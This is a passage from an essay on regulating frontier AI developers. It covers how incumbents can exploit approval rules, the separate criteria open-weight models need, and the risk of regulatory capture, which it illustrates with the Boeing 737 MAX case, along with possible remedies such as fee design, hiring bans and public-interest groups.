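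An established company might use the approval process against its rivals. If the regulator treats best practice as the minimum, a rich developer can adopt an expensive test, praise it in public comments and wait for the regulator to demand it from everyone. The regulator would limit this tactic if it required an equal level of protection rather than the same test.

Most protocols rely on monitoring users, closing suspicious accounts and repairing safeguards after release, but developers of open-weight models can do none of these things once other people have the weights. A regulator that insisted on these measures would refuse every open-weight protocol, however harmless the model. It needs separate criteria for open-weight models, such as whether the model is still safe after testers have deliberately trained its safeguards away. The weights of a model that could help someone build a biological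 weapon may well be too dangerous for anyone to publish. But if the regulator refused approval, a foreign developer could still publish a similar model, and the law would have restricted only the domestic developer.

### A regulator with five companies to learn from

A regulator of five developers would get most of its information from the companies it judges. It would hire their former employees, and its staff would know that the same companies offered the best-paid jobs in the field. People who advise governments have already begun moving to developers, and one leader of California's study now works at Anthropic.

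A regulator can approve a product without fully understanding a critical part of it, as the US Federal Aviation Administration did with the Boeing 737 MAX. The agency had long authorised Boeing's own employees to do much of the work of certifying its aircraft. Two 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after new flight-control software pushed their noses down. In 2020 the transportation committee of the House of Representatives concluded that Boeing had withheld crucial information about the software from the agency, and that the agency's oversight had failed. An AI regulator would depend on developers at least as much, because it would lack the decades of published engineering that aviation officials could draw on and their clear knowledge of what the product was supposed to do.

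Dependence can also affect how a regulator treats a company after approval. If an approved protocol turns out to be poor, the officials who accepted it share the blame, which gives them a reason to delay suspending it. A separate team should therefore handle suspensions. Financial dependence is easier to address. If five companies fund the regulator through equal fees, each provides a fifth of its budget. The legislature should set the fee so that no company can bargain over it.

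Banning reviewers from joining a developer for two years after leaving the regulator would make the job less tempting as a route into industry, but it would also make hiring harder, since the regulator already pays less than developers do. Banning them only from companies whose protocols they had reviewed would hardly help with hiring, because with five developers, an experienced reviewer may have reviewed protocols from all of them.

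Ayres and Braithwaite's *Responsive Regulation* proposed bringing public-interest groups into the negotiations as another remedy for capture. Such a group would see the same information as the regulator, take part in its discussions with the company and have the same right to go to court. For AI, the group's representatives would need security clearance and a duty to protect trade secrets, and somebody other than the developers would have to pay for their expertise. This could be slow and quarrelsome. But a board that politicians can't easily influence may end up hearing mainly from the companies it regulates, and an outside group with the right to appeal could challenge a lenient acceptance whether politicians or companies had pressed for it.
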